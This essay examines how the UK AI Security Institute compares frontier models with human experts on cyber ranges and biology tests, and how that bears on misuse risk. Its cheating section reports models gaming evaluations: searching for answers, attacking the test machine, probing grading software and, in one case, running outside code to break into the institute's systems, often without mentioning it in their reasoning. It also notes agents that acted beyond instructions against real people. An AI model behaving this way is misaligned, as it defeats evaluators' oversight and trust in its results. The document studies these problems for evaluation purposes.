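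AISI checked whether any single model was driving the earlier trend by leaving out one model at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, compared with 4.7 for the full set. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software results of METR, whose method it uses. That agreement is reassuring because METR's tasks are different. But leaving out models doesn't test the human task times used in the calculation. Refitting the trend with only the timed tasks would test them, and AISI reports no such test.

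### The Last Ones and its 20 hours

In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute had moved from adapting public puzzles to building its own cyber ranges because the puzzles were unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defensive monitoring.

The institute's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers two cyber ranges. One, called The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The institute counts how many steps a model completes. It doesn't include the ranges in its time horizons because two tasks are too few to fit a curve.

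AISI still offers a human yardstick for its ranges. Its July 2026 post *More compute, more capability* estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. That is two and a half working days, which fits AISI's earlier remark that the attacks Mythos Preview carried out would take professionals days of work. AISI gives no upper or lower bound for the estimate and mentions no timed human attempt alongside it. The published results would look the same if the true figure were 10 hours or 40.

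Models have now completed the range often enough for the 20-hour estimate to matter. AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 30% to over 80%. The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the industrial range, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the estimate is right, the best model in May 2026 could do a 20-hour job on its own about half the time, as long as nobody was defending the network.

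### Zero Energy

The institute then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, dated 1 December 2026, reports results from the hardest. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model has to gain control of the research part of the network. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

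The speed of the result drew most attention. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve a test that took five months to design, build and secure. This comparison is little help in judging the model against human experts, because the five months were spent making the test, and exams for people also take longer to write than to sit.

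The five hours also come from the fastest run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that this run took 5 hours 18 minutes and that the median was about 15 hours. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours. These are hours of machine time, whereas the 20 hours for The Last Ones are hours of human work. A reader who compares the two ranges without noticing this might conclude that Zero Energy, at 5 hours, is a shorter task than The Last Ones, at 20. Machine time also depends partly on how fast the hardware produces text, so better hardware would shorten it without making the model more capable.

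A human baseline for Zero Energy would show how long a professional would take to complete it, or whether one could complete it at all. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which summarises the technical report at some length, mentions neither an expert time nor a human attempt. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the closest thing to a human baseline is a review of its design by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary, the NCSC found no complete route to the target.

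If so, specialists looked for a way in and missed one that two models later found, but this is weaker evidence than a human baseline. Reviewing a design is different from attacking a running network for two days. The reviewers also could not have found a flaw that was absent from the design. The models reached internal systems from their starting point through a wrongly configured router, which was a mistake made in building the range.

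The other yardstick is the institute's own forecast. The institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the Zero Energy range, Engadget reports, but one did so the first time the institute used it. This is good evidence that the result surprised people who test these models for a living, but it does not show how the models compare with professional attackers.

### What the ranges leave out

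No range so far has had human defenders. In May 2026 AISI described its two existing ranges as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has initial access. Zero Energy added automated protection on individual machines, but it had no security team or anyone else to respond to incidents. Ghanem had criticised the old puzzles in a talk almost two years earlier for representing defensive monitoring poorly, so the institute has long known about this gap.

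Other omissions and errors affect Zero Energy in particular, and they don't all push in the same direction:

| Feature of Zero Energy | Likely effect on the models' results |
|---|---|
| No security team or incident response | Easier |
| Misconfigured router, so the models started further inside than the institute intended | Easier |
| One of Windows' built-in protections for passwords switched off | Easier |
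| Security updates from before September 2026 | Probably easier |
| No internet access | Harder |
| No real users, cloud services or outdated systems | Unclear, since these bring both weaknesses and defences |

The institute discloses these limits on its tests. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's explanation that the models began from a position of "assumed compromise", though without login details. The next version of the test will include starts both outside and inside the network. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions.

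The 20-hour estimate is for an expert who doesn't need to avoid detection, because the test network had no security team. The comparison with people would still be fair if professionals attacked the same undefended network, since both sides would benefit. But a professional who had to avoid detection would work more slowly, and might choose a stealthier route over a faster one. Nobody has measured how much a model would have to slow down to do the same. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result doesn't prove that a model could evade a capable security team.

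Adding defenders to cyber tests would again measure models against people, this time as opponents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests now probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They note that such tests cost much more and depend on the defenders' skill. A model that beat a weak team would look stronger than one that lost to a good team, so AISI would have to describe the defenders as carefully as it should describe its experts. In May 2026 AISI said it was adding active defences to its tests.

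### How much computing the model may use

The expert time for a task is the time an expert needs to finish it. A model in the same test may have to stop before it finishes because the institute limits how many tokens it can use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper mostly by the institute's researchers, compare a tight limit to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

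The institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons, so that results for old and new models are comparable. In July 2026 it reported that raising the limit to 50 million increased the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models at the time, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for another recent model. Models solved around 8% of the cyber tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

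A low token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. A one-minute task takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. Failure on a long task may therefore mean only that the model ran out of tokens. However, Mythos Preview finished all six of the longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens.

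Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones, so the choice of limit changes the doubling time as well as the horizon. An error that affected all the expert times equally would change only the horizon. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If that applied to the estimate of 4.7 months, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months.

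The 14-hour figure also warrants some caution. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours in May, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the figure exceeds the length of any task it tested. AISI also wrote in May that success rates without the limit were too high for it to calculate horizons. For the July figures it used a penalised fit, which steers the curve away from extreme estimates when there are few failures. This is a sensible method, but the resulting figure depends partly on the penalty.

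The number of tokens a model needs for a task also depends on the software around it, which lets it run commands and manage its work. In the Trends Report, AISI describes two weeks of work on this software for one model. The improved version needed about 13% as many tokens as the plain version to reach a 25% success rate on a set of practice tasks.

Prices give a rough idea of what token budget would be fair when comparing a model with a person. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million. At that price, 2.5 million tokens cost about $6 and 50 million about $115. An expert at $200 an hour, the rate in the fictional example in STREAM, would charge $2,800 for 14 hours. Even the larger budget is a small fraction of the expert's fee, so the time horizons at 2.5 million tokens probably understate how well models compare with experts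 for anyone paying for the work. A note published by METR (2026) makes the general point that where scores rise steeply with spending, a measure of ability has to account for that spending.

Conditions other than the budget seem less of a problem. McFadyen and colleagues told the models in the cyber tests whether they had succeeded, and let them keep trying if they had not. A person who submits a flag usually learns whether it is correct, so this gives the models little unfair advantage, though it would give them a large one on a written exam.

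### Cheating

Larger budgets mostly show that models are better than the published scores suggest, but cheating could make them look better than they are. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber tests without being instructed to. It defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not allow. Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked the computer running the test, or probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer.

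The institute's chart shows how often models tried to cheat, and The Decoder gives the figures. GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The institute treats these rates as minimums because the language model it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones.

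The damage from an attempt to cheat depends mostly on whether it succeeds without anyone noticing. The institute reads through the records of the runs behind its published results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in them. This doesn't rule out cheating that the reviewers failed to recognise. Asking the models doesn't help much, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

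If a model tried to cheat in 12% of runs, and one attempt in six succeeded unnoticed (an invented figure), its success rate would be at most two percentage points too high. That would hardly affect a comparison with people on a large set of tasks. The time horizon is more vulnerable because it depends heavily on a few long tasks, and a model may be more likely to look for a shortcut when the proper route is hard. In the institute's most extreme case, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. If unnoticed cheating is more common on long tasks, it would act like the growing error in the table of invented horizons and make progress look faster than it is.

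Detected cheating can also lower a model's score. AISI doesn't say whether it counts such runs as failures or discards them. Counting them as failures takes away attempts the model might have completed honestly, while discarding them leaves fewer attempts to base the score on.

An expert with a browser could also take shortcuts, such as finding a published solution to a public puzzle or asking a chatbot. Liu and colleagues used screenshots to check on their biologists, but the institute has not described a similar check on the experts it timed.

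Cheating also exposes a limit of both cyber yardsticks. A task's level and expert time apply to the route its designer intended. A model that reaches the flag another way, whether or not it breaks a rule, has solved a different and perhaps easier problem, so the label "ten years" or "eight hours" no longer describes what it did. On tasks with an intended solution, the institute can correct for this by reading the records. Zero Energy has no intended solution, so an expert time for it could come only from professionals who attacked the same network.

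## The argument from beating experts to greater risk, premise by premise

AISI draws a fairly limited conclusion about risk from its comparisons with experts. In the Trends Report it argues that, without robust safeguards, models' skills in biology and chemistry are available to everyone, including people who mean harm, and that "some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are eroding". Many readers go further and conclude that more people can now do serious damage. Their argument runs roughly like this:

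1. Models beat experts on the tests.
2. The tests measure the skills that experts would bring to a harmful project.
3. A malicious user can get that performance from a model in public use.
4. The user can act on it.
5. Lack of expertise is what stops such people now.
6. So more people can cause serious harm.

The conclusion holds if even a few more people succeed, so the premises don't have to be true of every novice, but they all have to be true of the same people. A model that supplies expertise makes no difference to someone who can't get into a laboratory, or to a trained biologist who already works in one.

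AISI doesn't itself draw the final inference to greater risk. It says that its tests don't capture every factor behind the real-world impact of these capabilities, and that the Trends Report is not a forecast. The report's appendix adds that results from controlled tests may not carry over to settings where cost, delays and the difficulty of fitting a model into other work matter.

### Models beat experts on the tests

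This premise is well supported for questions in biology and chemistry. The size of the lead is uncertain because AISI says little about the people who took its tests, but other evaluators have also found that models lead. The 2025 technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gives OpenAI's o4-mini a score of 45.1% on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, against 38.4% for human experts. SecureBio also found a lead. The pattern could be an illusion only if experts underperformed on several tests that different teams built.

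In cyber, a reader who starts the argument from the institute's results has to accept its judgement of what a professional could do.

### The tests measure the skills that matter

Ho and Berg looked at this premise most closely, in a June 2025 review of eight AI companies' testing for biological risk. Four had released no information about whether they ran such tests. Many of the tests the others reported were benchmarks, sets of closed questions that a program marks automatically. Benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

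The three most common public benchmarks differ greatly in how closely they resemble the work of making a biological weapon. Ho and Berg think the Virology Capabilities Test is the most informative, because its questions call for practical know-how that would matter to someone making a virus. LAB-Bench, which the American institute used in 2024, covers biology research in general. Ho and Berg find that the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is often like a science quiz, possibly because its builders designed it partly to help developers remove hazardous knowledge from models.

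Ho and Berg conclude that a model that does badly on such tests probably adds little risk, but that a good score is "highly ambiguous". The tests cover only some of what a harmful project requires, so failing suggests that something necessary is missing, while passing leaves open whether the other requirements are met.

The institute's own question sets should indicate risk better than a quiz does, since their writers work from risk models. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen also write that a full assessment would always combine question sets with longer tasks or randomised trials. But outsiders can't check how well the questions match the risk, because the questions and the risk models are private. Ho and Berg make the same complaint about developers' unpublished tests, which they had to take on trust. They suggest, though, that readers might trust third parties such as the institute more, because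 developers have an incentive to test too little.

A more basic objection is that no written test covers the later stages of a weapons project. Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that most assessments look only at the design of a biological agent. Turning an agent into a weapon takes further stages, each needing different skills, and someone has to coordinate them. She writes that even the American and Soviet state programmes had agents that failed partway through.

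Ho and Berg accept much of this. They say existing tests barely measure hands-on skill or access to equipment, and so don't address the objections of the people most sceptical about the risk. But they also say the tests cover a decent part of the process, and that the sceptics' objections may be too strong. Expert virologists discussing the dangers of synthetic viruses don't seem to treat manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

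They conclude that the tests make it plausible that models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but are not strong evidence of it. They therefore think Anthropic was largely right to switch on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not found the model dangerous, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it could for earlier models. A developer can reasonably take a precaution on that basis, but it is a weaker claim than premise 2, which says that the tests measure what matters.

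### A malicious user can get that performance

The people who run the institute's tests know how to get the most out of a model. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain that they would ideally test each model several times, each time with only the tools and techniques a particular kind of user would have. In practice they test each model once, with as many helpful techniques as possible. The score therefore estimates what highly skilled users could achieve, and they call this a compromise.

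A beginner typing into a chat window may get much less from a model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using models scored about half as high on a molecular biology test as the models did alone. Beginners also write worse prompts. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the conversations from the Active Site trial and found that the mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much less well than 2026 models do.

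That finding also suggests that the gap between skilled and unskilled users is shrinking. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen expect some tools that only experts use now to appear in ordinary chat products. If they do, today's expert score would roughly indicate what everyone gets later.

Safeguards vary widely between models, and AISI has found a way past them in every system it has tested. A user can also wait for freely available models to catch up. In December 2025, AISI used external data to estimate that the best of these were four to eight months behind the best closed models. If that gap holds, a model that anyone can download will probably be able to do whatever a closed model can do today within a year. This premise is therefore likely to become true eventually, even where it isn't true of the newest model and an ordinary user.

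### The user can act on it

Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, makes the most detailed case against this premise. She argues that written instructions contain only the part of their writers' knowledge that can be put into words. The rest is tacit knowledge, which includes manual skill, habits a scientist may be unaware of, and know-how that a team shares and loses when it breaks up.

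Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. The institute that designed it sent extensive protocols and samples to a production plant in Kazakhstan, but the staff there couldn't make the weapon until some of the designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to the plant took another three years of experiments. The staff were state-backed professionals, so the case is good evidence that documents alone are not enough.

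It is weaker evidence about models, because a model, unlike a document, can answer questions at any hour and examine a photograph of a failed experiment. But a model can't watch the staff and notice mistakes that nobody thought to ask about, as the visiting designers could. Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that novices can't tell good advice from bad, and the mixed results of the trials described earlier support this.

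Several biosecurity researchers think that the tacit knowledge argument makes people complacent. Jia, Chandler Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on their own laboratory experience to argue that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn:

| Skill | Time to acquire, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Routine manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
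| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues regard only the expert judgement at the bottom of the table as a real barrier for novices, and they think some dangerous projects would not need it. As evidence that novices can learn the basics, they cite the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an international genetic engineering competition each year. Those students presumably have teachers, proper laboratories and no reason to hide, so they are a poor guide to what somebody working alone in secret could do. The Soviet plant also got stuck on the fourth skill in the table, adapting a procedure, which Jia and colleagues themselves say can take years.

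In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can do this, but not how many others tried and failed. Controlling a chemical reaction is also a different problem from keeping something alive.

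Scientists' views of the barrier may also be unreliable. In SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a former research biologist writes that, when studied carefully, scientists tend to overestimate both their abilities and how hard it would be to write down what they know. If so, an expert who sincerely says that a skill can't be learned from a screen may be wrong.

The most useful new evidence comes from the reanalysis of the Active Site trial, in which novices with models did no better overall than those without, a result that seemed to support the sceptics. Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, looked closely at one task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill. But many of the 56 had also requested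 wrong materials, and their notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded.

On these figures, 27 of the 44 failures began with a plan that couldn't have worked, regardless of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of those people would have failed at the bench anyway, and the participants who got the plan right may have been more able. The researchers also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices, so a new trial might find more uplift. Better advice would have a limited effect, though, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

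### Lack of expertise is what stops people now

This premise has respectable support. The Belfer Center at Harvard judges that AI's most immediate misuse risk in biology is that it lowers the informational barriers that used to slow inexperienced people. Zhang and colleagues write that a growing number of people could gain enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse.

It is also the hardest premise to check. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), key evidence about malicious actors and the technical obstacles they face is confidential, and the law often prohibits testing because these weapons are dangerous. The institute refines its risk models with help from government experts, so it may have better grounds for the premise than it can publish.

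Other obstacles clearly do stop people, who need to get materials and equipment and use them without attracting attention. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) based its case against alarm mainly on these obstacles. It concluded that the models of its day gave a would-be attacker no meaningful advantage over the internet, and that information was in any case only one of the things an attacker needed. The first conclusion is out of date, at least for tasks on a screen, but the second still holds.

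In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera multiplies the odds of success at each step to get the odds for a whole weapons project. A project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has less than a 1% chance of succeeding. A model that made one step certain would only double that, to about 1.6%.

The calculation allows only one attempt at each step, however. If a person could try every step three times, and each attempt were an independent 50% chance, each step would succeed 87.5% of the time and the whole chain 39%. Real attempts are not independent, because somebody who fails for lack of skill tends to fail again for the same reason. The other barriers (money, materials and the risk of getting caught) still matter because they limit how many attempts a person can make. A model helps most when it leads someone who would otherwise repeat a failure to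 try something different, and least when the person can't try again.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) responds to the objection that materials and equipment are the true bottleneck. It argues that outsourcing, automation and amateur laboratories may make these easier to obtain, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around practical obstacles. If so, expertise and materials are not separate barriers, because an expert also knows what to get and what could be substituted. The argument is partly convincing, but the novices at Active Site mostly failed even with a stocked laboratory.

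Attacks also require intent. US universities awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, according to the official figure that Jia and colleagues cite, and hardly any of those graduates will ever try to hurt anyone. If trained people are common and attacks are rare, lack of expertise can't be the only thing preventing attacks.

The argument can hold even if very few people want to cause mass harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in a million does, whatever their training. In a country with 500,000 trained biologists, the expected number of people with both the wish and the knowledge would be 0.5. If models gave equivalent knowledge to 50 million adults, it would be 50. Most of the 50 would still lack a laboratory, patience or luck, so far fewer could succeed. But the number who could succeed might still be larger than before, and the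 conclusion requires only that increase.

Detection reduces that number further. Ouagrham-Gormley writes that in Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, the mere prospect of an inspection or police activity could make a programme stop work, move its equipment or destroy part of its stock. She adds that secrecy makes learning harder, because people who have to hide can't organise their work in ways that spread skills. A model may ease this problem by letting one person do more without recruiting colleagues who might talk. But if the model is commercial, its developer may notice what that person is doing.

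Even if more people could cause harm, harm might not rise in proportion, because defenders have the models too. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments, to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats using AI (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). The lab will take time to have any effect.

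So premise 5 is partly true. Lack of expertise is one of the things that stop people, and for some it may be the only remaining obstacle, but the published evidence doesn't show how many.

### Models that don't beat the experts

Even if the argument holds, a model below the expert baseline may still be unsafe, because it can help a novice if it knows more than the novice does. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with only the internet scored about 5%, against about 22% for expert virologists. A model that scored 15% would be well below the experts but would answer about three times as many questions correctly as the novices. It would also be wrong more than four times in five, and a novice would struggle to tell when. That would make its help less valuable, but it could still be useful, especially on steps where a novice would quickly notice a wrong answer and lose little by it.

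Ho and Berg's view that a low score is a good sign is therefore a sound rule of thumb for average scores, as long as the model is weak in every area. A model with a low average but a few strengths needs closer examination.

Even a model that only matches an expert's performance differs from an expert in ways that could increase risk. AISI notes that models write detailed protocols in seconds, where a human expert takes several hours, and tailor them to the reader's level of knowledge. An expert needs sleep, costs money, and can advise only so many people. An expert may also refuse to help or go to the police, which someone with bad intentions has to consider before asking. Thousands of people can use a model at the same time, and if its weights are public, nobody can withdraw it.

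Test scores don't measure any of this. Two models with the same score relative to experts will have very different consequences if one is available to a few dozen vetted laboratories and the other is free to download. The argument from beating experts sets the threshold at the expert average, but a model starts to matter well below that level to someone who has never been able to consult an expert.

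### Three hard cases

The argument can go wrong even when the test results are accurate, as three cases show.

Imagine a model that gets 20 of 100 biology questions right, including all five about the one step at which novices nearly always fail, while experts average 38. Its relative score is about −47%, which would usually be read as no cause for concern. Yet the model could give a novice who can manage every other step the help they lack. The WMDP Benchmark notes that some knowledge removes other obstacles, so the problem is not purely hypothetical, and the few decisive questions may not look especially important in the test. A single average would hide the problem. Results broken down by step would reveal it if the evaluator knew which step mattered, though evaluators may need to keep that secret.

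Conversely, a model can score well on questions that no attacker needs answered. Part of LAB-Bench, for example, asks models to find artificial errors inserted into public protocols. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct version, and they doubt that the inserted errors resemble the ones that occur in practice. Models could beat every expert on such questions without making an attacker any more dangerous. The same doubt applies to o4-mini's lead at finding errors in protocols, if an attacker could obtain a correct copy. The skill still has some value, since people who can spot a mistake in a text may also be better at working out what went wrong in an experiment. But the evaluator would have to show that link with evidence other than the test score.

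The remaining case is a model that equals an expert whom the attacker could have hired anyway. This is plausible in cyber, because AISI lists "less-skilled hackers for hire" as typical of its apprentice level. A criminal gang with money could already buy apprentice skills, so a model at that level gives it little beyond lower fees and one fewer accomplice who might betray it. A teenager with no money or contacts gains a great deal from the same model. In biology, people who would knowingly help with a weapon are presumably much harder to find, and a state that employs its own scientists may gain mainly speed. The added risk depends on the gap between the model and the best help each kind of attacker could get before. The expert baseline measures that gap only for an attacker who needed an expert's help and previously had no help at all.

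### Advising a user and acting alone

Because a model mostly advises in biology but can do the whole job in cyber, the premises carry different weight in the two fields:

| Premise | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Models beat experts on the tests | Experts sat the question sets | Rests mostly on estimates of what a professional would need |
| The tests measure the skills that matter | Written answers stand in for laboratory work | Simulated attacks resemble real ones but have had no human defenders |
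| A malicious user can get the performance | The user has to ask good questions and recognise good answers | The user has to set a goal and pay for the computing |
| The user can act on it | The main doubt | Largely unnecessary, since the model acts |
| Lack of expertise stops people now | Materials, equipment and detection also stop them | Skilled people are sometimes for hire, and equipment is cheap |

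In the Zero Energy test, the institute gave the models only an objective. GPT-6 Astra, the more expensive of the two models that succeeded, had a median cost of just $429 per run. With such a model, the premise about acting on the answer requires only that the user can start a run and choose its target.

Serious harm requires more than such a run, because an attacker also has to choose a victim, get past people who are watching, and turn control of a network into money or damage without being identified. The institute gave the models a narrow goal. It thinks a person steering the model could improve the results but, as Help Net Security notes, it didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. So its best cyber evidence is about a model acting alone, while its best evidence on people using a model comes from biology, where the model can't do the work itself.

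Some evidence comes from outside the tests. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but doesn't say how much the AI contributed or how skilled the attackers were. In 2026, agents under evaluation at several organisations took actions that their operators hadn't intended, and some reached real systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute's own case, in which agents took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened security.

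Those incidents don't fit the argument, because three of its five premises are about a malicious user and the incidents involved none. A model that acts beyond its instructions can cause harm without anybody wanting it to. A comparison with experts measures only how capable the model would be if it acted that way.

The contrast between the two fields may also fade. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the instruments. Someone who uses such a laboratory needs much less practical skill, but for now other people supply it. They built the laboratory, prepared its supplies, dealt with several equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved no living cells, and Turner notes that the work doesn't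 establish that novices could do anything dangerous with the laboratory. If such laboratories become common, though, whether a user can act on a model's advice will depend on who runs the laboratory and which requests it accepts.

### Agreeing in advance what a result would mean

Because so many premises are disputed, the same score can alarm one official and not another. That is the best reason to follow Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's advice to agree beforehand with the people who will use the results on whether beating a given baseline would be concerning.

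In this discussion, both sides have to say which premises they accept. An official who believes that expertise is the main barrier might want to know as soon as a model passes the average PhD holder. One who believes that materials and manual skill matter more might say that no score on a written test would worry him, and ask for a laboratory trial instead. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen allow for the second view, writing that a human baseline sometimes isn't enough and the evaluator also has to find out whether instructions as good as an expert's help people do better at a real task.

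*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* recommends early-warning thresholds based partly on human expert baselines, but it also reports that several models had already surpassed the experts on one of the tests. A threshold set that late can't give early warning about those models, and people who choose a threshold after seeing the scores may be tempted to set it where it suits them.

AISI has not said publicly whether it agreed anything with ministers or officials about its biology baseline before models passed it in early 2024. If it did, readers of the Trends Report would have learned more about the risk from a sentence on what the government had said it would do when a model beat the experts than from the size of the lead.

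## What to compare with once models have passed the experts

If officials and evaluators agree on a threshold in advance, they get one clear signal from it, when a model first passes. For most of the institute's biology and chemistry tests that moment is in the past. AISI dates it as follows:

| Test | When a model first beat the experts' average |
|---|---|
| Biology questions | Early 2024 |
| Troubleshooting questions | Mid-2024 |
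| Chemistry questions | Third quarter of 2024 |
| Questions about laboratory images (two tasks of three) | Mid-2025 |

Since then, nearly every leading model has scored above the expert baseline, so passing it no longer distinguishes one leading model from another. The relative score still changes, but the baseline is now only a fixed number to divide by. Two models that score 53% and 61% on the biology questions are about 40% and 60% ahead of the experts, but their raw scores give the same ranking. The baseline remains useful for weaker models, such as small ones that run on a laptop, and for tests where people still lead.

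In the STREAM reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to explain why if a human comparison would not be appropriate or feasible, and to offer another point of comparison. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, is plausibly such a case, because nobody knows how long a professional would need or whether one could finish. A human comparison is feasible for the biology question sets, since people have taken them, but it is no longer informative.

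### The best expert

An evaluator can compare models with the best expert instead of the average one. SecureBio does this by reporting the percentage of its experts that each model outscored. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had outscored all of them on every SecureBio knowledge test, and GPT-5.5 had already come close. This measure also stops showing improvement once a model outscores every expert, though that happens later than with a comparison to the average.

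SecureBio describes the people as subject-matter experts with PhD-level knowledge, but its account of the knowledge tests in the GPT-5.5 report doesn't include how many there were. SecureBio does report that the three staff scientists who examined GPT-5.5 by hand all had PhDs, had 36 years of laboratory experience between them, and spent about 22 hours talking with the model.

These experts often answered only some of the questions, so one of them can outscore a model by luck. Suppose a model scores 54% on a full test, and a virologist would score 50% if she took all of it. If she answers only ten questions, she has a 38% chance of getting at least six right and appearing to beat the model. With 20 such virologists, at least one would almost certainly do so. This makes it more impressive that GPT-5.6 Sol beat every expert.

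The fairest comparison would score the model on the same questions that each person answered. Even without that, SecureBio's result is good evidence that the models outscore the experts on these tests, as long as the experts made a serious effort.

### When the model refuses

Refusals make the comparison harder to interpret. SecureBio bases some scores only on the questions a model answered. On the human pathogens test, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 both scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but Opus 4 refused over 90% of the test and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. If a model refuses the most alarming questions, and those are also the hardest, its score on the rest will overstate its ability.

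How refusals are scored can change how the models rank. On the rare-knowledge test, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% with refusals left out, against 53.2% for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16% of the test. Counting those refusals as zero would have lowered its score to about 53%, level with GPT-5.5.

Counting every refusal as zero can understate the help a user gets, though, because a response that includes a refusal can still be useful. On a protein-design test, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined but suggested a safer alternative, which earned marks because it met many of the original requirements. In one task it stated a refusal in every run and still scored above zero.

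People who read that a model beat every expert also need to know which version did so. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's content filters off. On one of SecureBio's computer-based tasks, a variant trained not to refuse set a new record, while the version intended for launch refused the task. In SecureBio's tests of the safeguards after the limited release, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of harmless ones. The best-protected models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. So the public version's safeguards block much, but not all, of the capability measured in the comparison with experts.

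### Experts with more time, colleagues or a model

The institute could also give the human experts more help. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen allow for several baselines on one question set, and their method doesn't rule out using a group of specialists who have a week to work, or a group with an AI model.

Specialists working with a model may be the most informative comparison group, because their score would show whether people still add anything. If a model scores 61% alone and experts using it reach 75%, the experts add 14 points. If they also score 61%, they add nothing the test can detect. If they score 55%, they are overruling correct answers, as novices seem to have done in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

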